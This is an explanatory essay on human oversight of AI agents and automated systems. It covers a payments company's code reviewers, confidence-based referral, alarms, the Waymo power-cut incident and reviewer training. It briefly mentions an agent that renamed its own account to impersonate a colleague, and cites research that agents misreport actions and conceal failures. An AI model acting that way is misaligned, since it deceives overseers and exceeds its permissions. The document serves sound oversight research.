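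Looking for the missing pennies is a poor use of a reviewer's 2.4 minutes per change. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs over days or weeks and change the system. A missing penny is easy to overlook in one refund, but over 100,000 refunds it adds up to £1,000, which an accountant would probably notice.

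Protection against these failures doesn't have to depend entirely on a reviewer spotting them in the code, but for other failures it might. Suppose a change copies merchants' bank details to a place where outsiders can read them. Nobody can make the details secret again, and software can search only for the kinds of leak it has been programmed to recognise. A company with limited training time should focus it on failures like this, where a person's judgement before release is the main protection.

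### Referring cases when confidence is low

Some systems send only their uncertain cases to a person. A model that sorts cases into "safe" and "unsafe" usually produces a probability for each answer. The system acts by itself when the higher probability is above a set threshold and refers the case otherwise. A company using an AI agent could instead have the agent rate its own confidence, or run it several times and refer the cases where the results differ.

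If this works well, people see fewer cases, and a larger share of them contain failures. The payments company's fifty reviewers together read 10,000 changes a day. Suppose the agent referred only the 500 it was least confident about and released the rest without review. Each reviewer would then have 10 changes a day, with 48 minutes for each. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for an ideal reviewer, including that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In that calculation, reviewers who read everything catch 38% of failures at a d′ of 2.5.

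| Share of failures among the referred 5% | Chance that a referred change is faulty | All failures caught, d′ = 2.5 | All failures caught, d′ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (confidence is uninformative) | 1 in 50,000 | 2% | 4% |
| 30% | 1 in 8,333 | 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 1 in 4,167 | 45% | 55% |
| 90% | 1 in 2,778 | 72% | 83% |

The last column assumes that the extra time makes reviewers much better at telling faulty changes from sound ones, which may not be true. If d′ does not improve, referral is better than reading everything only if slightly more than half of the failures are in the referred pile. The decision therefore depends on how often the agent is unsure when it is wrong.

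Unfortunately, confidence is least reliable on cases unlike the training data, which include many rare failures. To see why, imagine a simple model that estimates whether a change is safe from the number of tests it passes:

probability that the change is safe = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −2 + 0.1 × tests passed

A change that passes 20 tests gets a 50% probability of being safe, and one that passes 50 gets 95%. Suppose no change in the training data passed more than 60 tests, and then the agent writes one that passes 120 nearly identical tests. The formula gives it a probability of 99.995%, higher than for any change in the training data, even though that data included nothing like it. The probability depends on how far a case lies on the "safe" side of a line, not on how far it lies from the training data.

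Larger models are more complicated but can fail in the same way. Running the agent five times may not help, because it could misunderstand an unusual request the same way each time.

Good average results can hide this problem. Suppose an agent is confident about 10,000 changes, only 10 of which are unusual, and it gets just those 10 wrong. It would be right 99.9% of the time when confident, despite being wrong about every unusual change.

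The company could rely less on the agent's confidence by also referring changes to a person based on what they might do. Any change that writes to the table of paid merchants would go to a person, even if the agent were certain about it. The company could also refer changes that look unlike past ones. To estimate what these rules miss, it could refer a random sample of the changes the agent is confident about, but the sample would have to be very large because serious failures are so rare.

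### Making the failure and the situation clear

A person who receives a case has to see that something is wrong and find out what has happened so far. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until it can no longer compensate. At the payments company, software that resends failed payouts could hide a failing bank connection. The share of payouts that eventually arrived would look normal while the number of attempts rose, so the overseer's display should show both.

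She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The agent described earlier, which could not reach a colleague and renamed its own account to match his, would have been far easier to oversee if it had stopped and reported the failure.

Alarms help when a rare event needs a quick response, and Bainbridge thought that operators might need alarms on their alarms. She also warned that too many flashing lights confuse people. Very accurate alarms can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faulty changes and goes off for only 0.1% of sound ones. If there are 10,000 changes a day and one faulty change every five days, the alarm would go off falsely about 10 times a day, or about 50 times for every real fault it detects. Staff could learn to dismiss every alarm. Grouping alarms that have the same cause and ranking them by potential harm would help. Someone also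 has to test the alarm regularly, because when it stays silent, staff can't otherwise tell whether it is broken or there are no faults to detect.

Gaube and colleagues regard a successful handover as the least demanding of three standards for oversight. The second is detecting errors, and the most demanding is performing better together than either the person or the AI would alone. Even a handover takes time, because the person has to understand the current situation.

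A short summary can save some of that time. For a double payment, it might include these facts: the system held the batch at 14:02, the total was £38,000 more than the company owed, 212 merchants appeared twice, someone released a change to the retry code at 11:30, and the bank's deadline is 16:00. The reviewer then knows what has happened recently, what state the system is in and how long she has. If the summary also suggests a cause, it should clearly separate that from the facts, because a wrong suggestion could send her looking in the wrong place.

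The company should generate those facts from its logs. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can misreport what they did and even conceal failures, and suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions. The handover summary also shouldn't consist only of instructions. According to Bainbridge, people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice at thinking.

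### Buying time and calling a specialist

Staged execution, in which a change first applies to a small share of merchants, can limit the damage from a failure while someone works out what is happening. Suppose the company makes 10,000 payouts an hour, worth £100 each on average, and a faulty change duplicates 2% of them. A full release would overpay merchants by £20,000 an hour, while a release to 1% of merchants would overpay by £200 an hour and still produce two duplicates in that time for someone to notice.

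Staging works less well for failures that are rare even after release. If the change duplicates one payout in 100,000, a full release would produce a duplicate about every ten hours. A release to 1% of merchants would take about six weeks to produce one, and by then the company would probably have released the change to everyone.

Making actions reversible also gives people more time to step in. The software can mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. It can hold new payouts in a queue for two hours, during which anyone on duty can cancel them. These measures slow down everyday work a little, so the company has to weigh that delay against the risk of a rare, large loss.

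Escalating flagged changes to a specialist would help with a different problem: hardly anyone sees enough failures to learn from them. If all fifty reviewers behaved like the ideal reviewer described earlier, together they would flag about 24 changes a day and catch about 17 serious failures a year. A specialist handling all these flags would have about 20 minutes for each. In the first year, the specialist would expect to see between 11 and 12 of the 20 kinds of failure, while a typical reviewer would have at most one failure on screen.

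However, the specialist sees only what reviewers flag and may arrive too late, as the captain of flight 447 did. Bainbridge adds that a supervisor who hasn't kept up the relevant knowledge cannot take over. Escalation therefore works much better for cases that the system can hold, such as a change awaiting release, than for emergencies already in progress.

### How much of the task to automate

How much work a company gives a machine may affect how well people cope when the machine fails. Researchers call this the degree of automation. It rises as the machine takes on later stages of a task, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It also rises as the machine does more within any one stage.

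Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was 0.51 for performance when the automation worked and −0.34 for performance when it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (average −0.29). The harm seemed most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

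These averages describe how consistently performance changed, so they do not show how many more failures an overseer would miss. Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and some of those found no decline.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments. They would rather derive design principles inductively. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the idea of a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of the concerns about using it in design.

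The trade-off seems plausible enough to guide a few choices, but not to settle them. The payments agent chooses what to change and writes the code, so it is well past the point where the experiments suggest harm becomes more likely. For a small set of dangerous changes, the company could have the agent gather the relevant code and past incidents and an engineer write the change. Doing this for every change would lose most of the agent's benefit to guard against one failure in 50,000.

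Giving people more to do can also backfire. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

### Robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis contact remote workers every day when they can't proceed or are unsure how to. The workers answer queries from the car or suggest what to do, and generally leave the steering and braking to the car. Waymo (2026) reported in a blog post that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one worker for about 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once.

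This arrangement works if cars rarely need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before crossing.

Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission describes what followed. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

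Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

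SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook stops for cars, since the filing lists only 829 cars. The retrieval figures in the two accounts are consistent, since 63 retrievals would be just under 4% of 1,593 stops.

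A rise in demand can overwhelm remote staff. Suppose, as an invented example, that remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and that 400 cars are on the road. If each car normally drives for an hour between requests, fewer than 7 requests arrive a minute and no car waits long. During a power cut, each car might drive for only 10 minutes between requests, so the cars would send 40 requests a minute if none had to wait. Because workers can answer only 20, each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes on average (400 ÷ 20). It spends 10 of those minutes driving and 10 waiting, so half of the fleet is standing still at any moment and can block the streets even if each car behaves reasonably.

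Stopping is a safe state for one uncertain robotaxi on a quiet road, but it was less safe when many stopped at once in a city where fire engines needed to get through. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety quoted in Fortune (2025), called the disruption an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company had kept a procedure that suited a smaller fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, according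 to SFCTA, so the people trying to clear the road had trouble reaching the company.

Waymo's remedies let people make one decision for many cars. According to Waymo, a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole area as having no power so that cars there need less confirmation. This should help in the next power cut, but it may help less in an event that causes many different questions at once.

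The payments company could face a similar surge if a partner bank reversed a whole day's settlements and the software held thousands of payouts. To prepare, it could let reviewers approve or cancel payouts with the same cause as a group, and keep a separate line for urgent calls. It should also estimate how many cases a single cause could produce at once, because that number will be far higher than the daily average.

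A remote worker can also make things worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office that draws on letters from seven companies, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car's uncertainty was warranted, but it relied on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

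The same report criticises the companies for differences in the delay between car and worker, which by their own figures averaged between 80 and 300 milliseconds. That could matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, as Tesla allows at up to 10 miles per hour. It probably matters less when a worker advises a stationary car, because a person takes far longer than 300 milliseconds to understand a junction. The companies' refusal to disclose how often their cars receive help seems more serious, since outsiders need that information to judge whether there are enough workers.

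Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance. A new California law will introduce penalties from July 2028 for cars that block emergency services for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Companies will also have to provide a local technician whom responders can contact, and tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. The law should make handovers to people on the street easier, but companies will still have to work out how to avoid the backlog.

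Stopping is harder to rely on where traffic moves fast. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. If a car stops in a freeway lane, the drivers behind it may have only seconds to react, and a remote worker can do little to help in that time.

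### Design proposals for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues collect proposals for helping people oversee AI agents and sort them into six groups: adding deliberate friction, choosing which decisions need a person, monitoring how people review, training, managing workload, and designing the overseer's role. They report no experiments of their own and call on others to evaluate the proposals. Other researchers have tested some of the underlying ideas, but mostly on tasks quite unlike the payments reviewer's.

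| Proposal | At the payments company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the agent's answer | Write down what the change should do before opening it | Brought no overall gain for physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment |
| Prompt people to reflect at high-stakes moments | Answer "what would show that this is unsafe?" | Researchers have studied similar prompts in AI-assisted search |
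| Add a second review for consequential actions | Two people approve changes to payouts | Two people searching together did not overcome the low-prevalence effect in Wolfe and colleagues' work |
| Use automatic checks for what needs no judgement | Compare payouts with amounts owed | In the coding experiment described earlier, defects that passed the checks often got past people too |
| Track how often people override the system as they tire | Compare rejection rates early and late in a shift | Researchers have studied fatigue with repeated alerts in a clinical system |
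| Track whether people seek more evidence as stakes rise | Record whether reviewers open related files | A new proposal, still to be tested |
| Check whether an agent's style changes as its overseers tire | Compare the agent's descriptions early and late in a shift | A new proposal, still to be tested |

Several other proposals match the measures above. *Bounded autonomy* means specifying what an agent may do without approval, and *action gating* requires explicit verification before a consequential step. In *batch review*, the agent finishes a logical unit of work before a person looks at it, so that related actions can be judged together. A reviewer might notice that one change alters the refund code and another removes the test for it, although either would look harmless alone. But a batch also gives her more to read at once, and the company would need to find out whether that outweighs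 the benefit.

Approval steps could easily become another routine, so the company should reserve them for actions that are hard to undo. It should remove any step that almost never affects a decision, unless the step is there to prevent a very serious failure.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the company rewarded long review times, for example, reviewers could leave a change open without reading it. Early evidence also suggests that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

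The proposals about the overseer's role need no new software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and not giving oversight to people who benefit when an output is approved. The payments company's 200 changes a day may be such a target. Even an ideal reviewer's flags would nearly all be false alarms, so a manager who judged her by delayed releases would penalise her for doing the job well.

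## Training people for failures not on the syllabus

Even after the payments company has automated every check it can, some failures will depend on a reviewer's judgement, including some of kinds that nobody listed. Trainers can't rehearse these, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general strategies. She did not think written procedures would be enough, because they never cover every possibility. She also found it ironic that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think when the instructions don't cover a problem.

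One general strategy for a payments reviewer is to follow one merchant's money through the change from start to finish and compare what leaves the company with what it owes. That would expose a double payment whatever caused it, but not a leak of bank details. Even a general strategy covers only some failures, so trainers need to know which failures each one catches.

Psychologists call it transfer when people apply what they learned in training to a case they did not train for. The experiments below suggest that people can learn a general principle by practising specific failures, if the practice is varied enough.

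### Unannounced and varied practice

Some of the researchers who staged the surprise stall described earlier also compared two ways of practising the same failures. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them hardly knew. They had to learn what happens when one engine produces less thrust than the other. The aircraft turns and rolls towards the weak engine. Below about 80 knots, the controls can no longer counter this, and adding power to the good engine makes it worse.

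Every pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying in all. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four were low passes with an engine failure.

Ten pilots had predictable training. The researchers told them in advance what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots finished one type of run before starting the next, with few differences between repetitions. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They had to work out what it was, and heard the explanation after the first run of each pair. The type of failure changed after every two runs. The researchers also varied the wind, when the failure happened and which side it affected, and sometimes added turbulence or poor visibility.

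During practice, the second group took longer to identify the failures. A training manager who judged the two methods by performance in practice would probably have chosen the predictable one.

In the main test, pilots took off from a different airport in a crosswind, and the right engine gradually lost more than half of its thrust. Later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both. They could keep the speed up or descend steeply with little power. Setting the two throttles unevenly would also help keep the aircraft straight.

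| Result in the surprise test | Unannounced, varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage with the throttles set unevenly in the helpful direction | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
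| Average time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |

The differences in landings and throttle use were statistically significant, but the two differences in recognition time were not. The rudder times look far apart, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named that failure correctly, so the gap could easily be chance. Varied practice clearly helped pilots manage the problem, and they also found it easier to understand. The experiment doesn't show that it helped them notice the problem sooner. That matters for a payments reviewer, who has to notice a failure before she can manage it.

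The researchers also tested the pilots on an unrelated failure, in which the airspeed reading fell steadily below the true speed, mainly to check that the two groups were otherwise alike. Pilots took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem after varied practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice, a difference that was not significant. Varied practice therefore had a large benefit in a new situation that relied on the practised principle, but no detectable benefit in one that did not. With ten pilots in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

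The small groups also make the size of the main result uncertain. By a standard calculation, the true gap in successful landings could be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points. Practice was too short to make anyone proficient, and the tests came straight after it, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. Assignment was not entirely random either, because the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with more experience of similar aircraft into the predictable group to balance the groups. If that had any effect, it probably helped the predictable group, which did worse.

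Three pilots in the varied group lost roll control while practising, so they had already experienced the main danger in the test. The difference in landings remained significant when the researchers excluded them. But the experiment combined surprise, variety and mixed order, so it can't show which mattered most, and a company that copied only one might get much less benefit.

### A four-step routine for surprised pilots

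Another approach is to teach people what to do whenever something surprises them, whatever the cause. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a routine with the initials COOL:

1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. **Observe.** Call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing before trying to explain it.
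3. **Outline.** Work out what does and doesn't make sense, and form a diagnosis. If the cause remains unclear, describe the behaviour, such as "difficulty controlling pitch".
4. **Lead.** Make a plan and carry it out.

Older routines for pilots' decisions start with a diagnosis, which is the step that surprise makes hardest. COOL puts two simpler steps first.

Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and practised it in a simulator. Another 12 heard the same briefing on startle and surprise and flew the same training scenarios, but did not learn the routine. Everyone then flew four scenarios: a wing flap that failed to extend, a piece of cargo that broke loose, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and an unreliable airspeed reading. The researchers scored each pilot against a list of criteria.

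| Average share of criteria met | Learned the routine | Did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The pilots who had learned the routine made better decisions but did not understand the problems any better. None of the 24 pilots worked out that cargo had moved. Even so, 5 of 11 pilots with the routine flew higher than instructed to leave themselves more room, compared with 1 of 11 without it. The routine may be useful for failures that nobody has imagined, because it can improve what people do even when they have the wrong explanation or none.

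The routine also made the pilots' immediate responses worse. When the flap failed, all 12 pilots without the routine kept the aircraft from banking too steeply, but only 8 of the 12 with it did. When the cargo shifted and the nose pitched up, five of the eight pilots whose recordings showed the order of their actions began reading out their instruments before they had brought the nose back down. The researchers had told them that flying the aircraft always came first, and the pilots had all agreed.

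Landman and colleagues suspect that some pilots were too keen to try the procedure because they knew it was the point of the experiment. The researchers still recommend practising when to start it, and suggest adding "fly" as a first step. Some pilots found the procedure too elaborate for a real emergency. Their suggestions included having the pilot who isn't flying do the observing.

Pilots rated the routine useful, but those who used it did not report less anxiety, and their mental effort was, if anything, slightly higher. The test came immediately after training, with a reminder of the four steps attached to the controls. Far fewer pilots might remember the routine a year later.

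A payments reviewer can usually take a second look at a suspicious change while it is on hold, but if the change is already live, she should pause the payouts before she looks any further. A routine for reviewers should therefore begin with "make it safe", and trainers should drill reviewers on that step until nobody skips it.

### Experiencing failures instead of hearing about them

The pilots in both experiments knew that training would involve failures, but many organisations only warn overseers that the system can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people who experience failures in training do better than people who only hear about them.

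The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. The students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps to fix it. All of them first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. They then learned to use the aid, with a warning that it could fail and that they should check the system themselves.

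For half of the participants, the aid handled all ten faults in training correctly. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These participants recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the record after each unit to ensure that they all knew about the missed alarms by the end of training.

In the 100-minute test, the aid correctly reported the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the people who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The latter group had also looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed fine, about 19 times a minute versus 14.

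Experiencing a failure in training therefore helped much more than a warning alone. But when the aid missed another fault a little later, only 22% of the warned group overlooked it, almost the same share as in the experienced group. The warned group had learned from one real failure what their training left out. An overseer of rare failures would learn this too late, because the first real failure is the one the organisation wanted to prevent. Training let the experienced group learn the same lesson from a fault that harmed nobody.

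The benefit did not extend to a different type of failure. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of participants followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between those who had learned that the aid could fail to raise an alarm and those who had not.

Bahner and colleagues report the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment with the same kind of aid. People whose training included wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but there was no sign that they looked more often for faults when the aid gave no alert. The researchers conclude that training should include failures of every system function people might rely on.

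A later experiment found much the same limit a week after training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults relied heavily on it when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. Overall, people made far more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. The groups trusted the aid to different degrees at the end of training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

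These findings seem to conflict with the pilots' success in a new situation. One possible explanation is that training carries over when a new failure calls for a check people have practised. Pilots who had learned to manage uneven thrust could use that skill on a combination of failures they had never met. Watching instruments when no alarm is sounding differs from verifying a diagnosis, so practising one does little for the other. If this explanation is right, trainers should ask whether people already know a check that would reveal a new failure, which would matter more than how similar the failure looks to one they have practised.

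The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, stating that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiments support this if "prevent" means eliminate, since even people who had experienced missed alarms overlooked about one in five of the later ones. Still, a fall from 80% to 18% would be valuable. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the true improvement could be considerably smaller. The faults also occurred every few minutes, which is very different from one change in 50,000.

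The experiment also shows what to look for in an overseer before anything goes wrong. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, people who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. But one in five of the people who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong and still drew the wrong conclusion, so more checking would not have helped them.

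### General instruction about AI

Organisations may prefer a general course on AI because they can buy the same one for everybody and don't have to build faulty cases. Such a course typically covers what the system can do, how to write requests for it and how to judge its answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with physicians who had completed 20 hours of this kind of training.

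The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual resources. One group, chosen at random, received the unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

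Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, only three of which had faulty recommendations. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the faulty advice.

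The trial shows that 20 hours of instruction did not make physicians immune to bad advice. Every participant had received the instruction, so we can't tell whether it helped; untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, or 30. Still, a company would be unwise to treat a certificate from a general AI course as evidence that a reviewer will catch the agent's mistakes.

A follow-up trial added help while physicians were making their decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and again put serious errors into three. Half also received two nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second gave each recommendation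 an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three other AI models.

Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they received both nudges together, the trial can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the light. The accuracy figure alone might do little, since in the heart-sound experiment described earlier, a headline accuracy of 96% seems to have made people doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

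The light is closer to an extra detector than to training. It may not help a physician who later works without it, and it helps only if the other models catch the error. They might well catch mistakes that researchers inserted on purpose but miss an unusual case that every model gets wrong in the same way. At the payments company, such a light would be green for nearly every change, and a green light on a faulty change could leave the reviewer worse off than having no light.

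Both trials are preprints, and half the cases in each contained errors. Neither trial had physicians practice finding errors and then told them whether they had found them, which seems to have helped the students in the spacecraft simulation. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly. But if the payments company has one day to train each reviewer, it should spend most of that day on practice with faulty changes and very little on lectures about AI.

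### A one-day programme for payments reviewers

Nobody in these experiments reviewed an agent's code, so the programme below is a first attempt that the company would have to test. It starts by sorting the 20 kinds of failure into families. Reviewers should be able to detect every kind in a family by asking the same question.

| Family | Kinds of failure | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of payments | A retry pays again; a refund also triggers a payout; a batch skips some merchants; a cancelled payout still leaves | How many times can this payment leave? |
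| Wrong amount | A refund is a penny short; a fee applies twice; the code converts a currency twice; a balance ignores refunds | What happens to £100 if I work it through by hand? |
| Missing safeguard | The fraud check is off; the payout limit is too high; an alert is silent; a large payment needs no approval | What used to stop a bad payment here? |
| Wrong order | A payout leaves before the fraud check ends; a reversal arrives before its payment; a payout misses the bank's deadline; money goes to an old account after an update | What if these events happen the other way round? |
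| Exposed data | Bank details go to open storage; card numbers appear in a log; one merchant sees another's sales; real data reaches a test system | Who can read this afterwards? |

The questions are the general strategies, and reviewers use the kinds of failure to practise them. A reviewer who has learned to ask how many times a payment can be sent has a reasonable chance of catching a double payment, even if its cause is not in the table.

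#### Which kinds to show and which to hold back

Each reviewer should practise 12 kinds of failure and meet the other eight for the first time in a later test. The company holds back one whole family, including its question, and one kind from each of the other four families. For example, a reviewer's training might leave out everything about exposed data, as well as the refund that triggers a payout, the double currency conversion, the raised payout limit and the early reversal.

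This copies the two surprise tests in the flight simulator. The four single kinds of failure test whether a reviewer can apply a question she has practised to a new failure. The held-back family tests what she does when none of her questions fit. If she catches most of the four single kinds but none of the held-back family, she needs to learn more questions, and extra examples from the families she has already practised would be a poor use of her time.

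Some kinds of failure will be harder to spot than others, so the company should not hold back the same eight from everyone. It can divide its 50 reviewers into five groups of ten and hold back a different family from each. It can also rotate the single kinds so that 30 reviewers practise any given failure and 20 do not. Comparing how the two sets of reviewers do on the same faulty change would show how much the practice helped. Reviewers should agree not to discuss the cases until everyone has taken the test.

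Holding back some failures, such as leaked bank details, leaves people unprepared for them, but the test can take place just a week after training. Trainers should teach everyone the kinds they missed straight after the test. Each reviewer can expect 0.88 serious failures a year, and the eight held-back kinds, out of 20, account for 0.35 of those. If every reviewer trained in the same week, the whole company would expect about 0.4 failures of a held-back kind before the test. If the company can't accept even a week's delay for a very harmful failure, it could teach that one from the start.

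#### How to vary and order the cases

Each of the 12 kinds appears twice during the day, making 24 faulty changes. The first time, the agent's description leaves out the dangerous part. The second time, the agent mentions it but gives a convincing, wrong reason why it is safe. The training includes both versions because the students who learned to distrust the aid when it was silent still believed its explanations. Some of the faulty changes should pass all the automatic tests, so that reviewers also learn not to rely on the tests.

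The two versions should differ in everything unrelated to the fault, including the part of the code, the length of the change, the position of the faulty line and the tone of the description. Otherwise reviewers may remember the retry failure by the length of the change or the cheerful tone of its description.

Another 24 changes are sound, but about half of them should look suspicious. One, for example, alters the table of paid merchants only because someone renamed a column.

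The trainers split the 48 changes into three sets of 16, each with eight faulty and eight sound. The first set introduces eight kinds of failure. The second introduces the other four and repeats four from the first, and the third repeats the eight that have appeared only once. The order within each set is random, except that two failures from the same family never appear in a row. Reviewers don't know how many changes are faulty or which kinds of failure to expect.

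| Part of the day | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Introduction to the questions and the routine for surprises | 30 |
| First set of 16 changes, with feedback | 104 |
| Second set | 104 |
| Third set | 104 |
| Exercise with a faulty change that is already live | 45 |
| Questions | 18 |
| Lunch and breaks | 75 |

The 104 minutes allow 4 minutes to review each change, then 4 minutes of feedback on each faulty one and 1 minute on each sound one. Reviewers normally have only 2.4 minutes per change. If they do well at the slower pace and badly at the normal one, the company should give them fewer changes to review.

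In the last exercise, merchants are already receiving double payments in a copy of the payment system. The reviewer has to make the system safe by pausing payouts, then calm down, list what she can see, describe the problem and decide what to do next. The trainer should interrupt anyone who starts investigating while money is still leaving. For some reviewers, the trainer could use a failure that does not require a pause, so they also practise deciding whether one is necessary.

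#### What feedback to give

Feedback should come straight after each decision. If a reviewer approves a faulty change, the trainer runs it in the test system and shows her the duplicate payment in the merchant's account. Seeing this is closer to experiencing a failure than reading about double payments on a slide.

The trainer then finds out why she missed it, which requires a record of the files she opened and a sentence from her explaining why she approved the change. If she never opened the file with the fault, the feedback should cover where to look. If she opened it but misread it, the trainer should ask her what else the evidence could mean and which fact would distinguish the two explanations, because telling her to check more carefully would not help.

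Reviewers also need feedback on changes they judged correctly. A reviewer who rejected a faulty change because its description was badly written has learned to judge changes by their descriptions, and will approve the next faulty one if the agent writes well. When a reviewer rejects a sound change, the trainer should show her the quickest check that would have confirmed it was sound.

Half of the changes in training are faulty because, at the real rate, a reviewer would have to check 1.2 million ordinary changes, or about 27 years of work, to see 24 failures. After this training, reviewers may expect faults too often and hold up too many sound changes. Trainers should tell them the real rate and how much harm the company thinks each type of mistake does, then track how many changes they reject in the following weeks.

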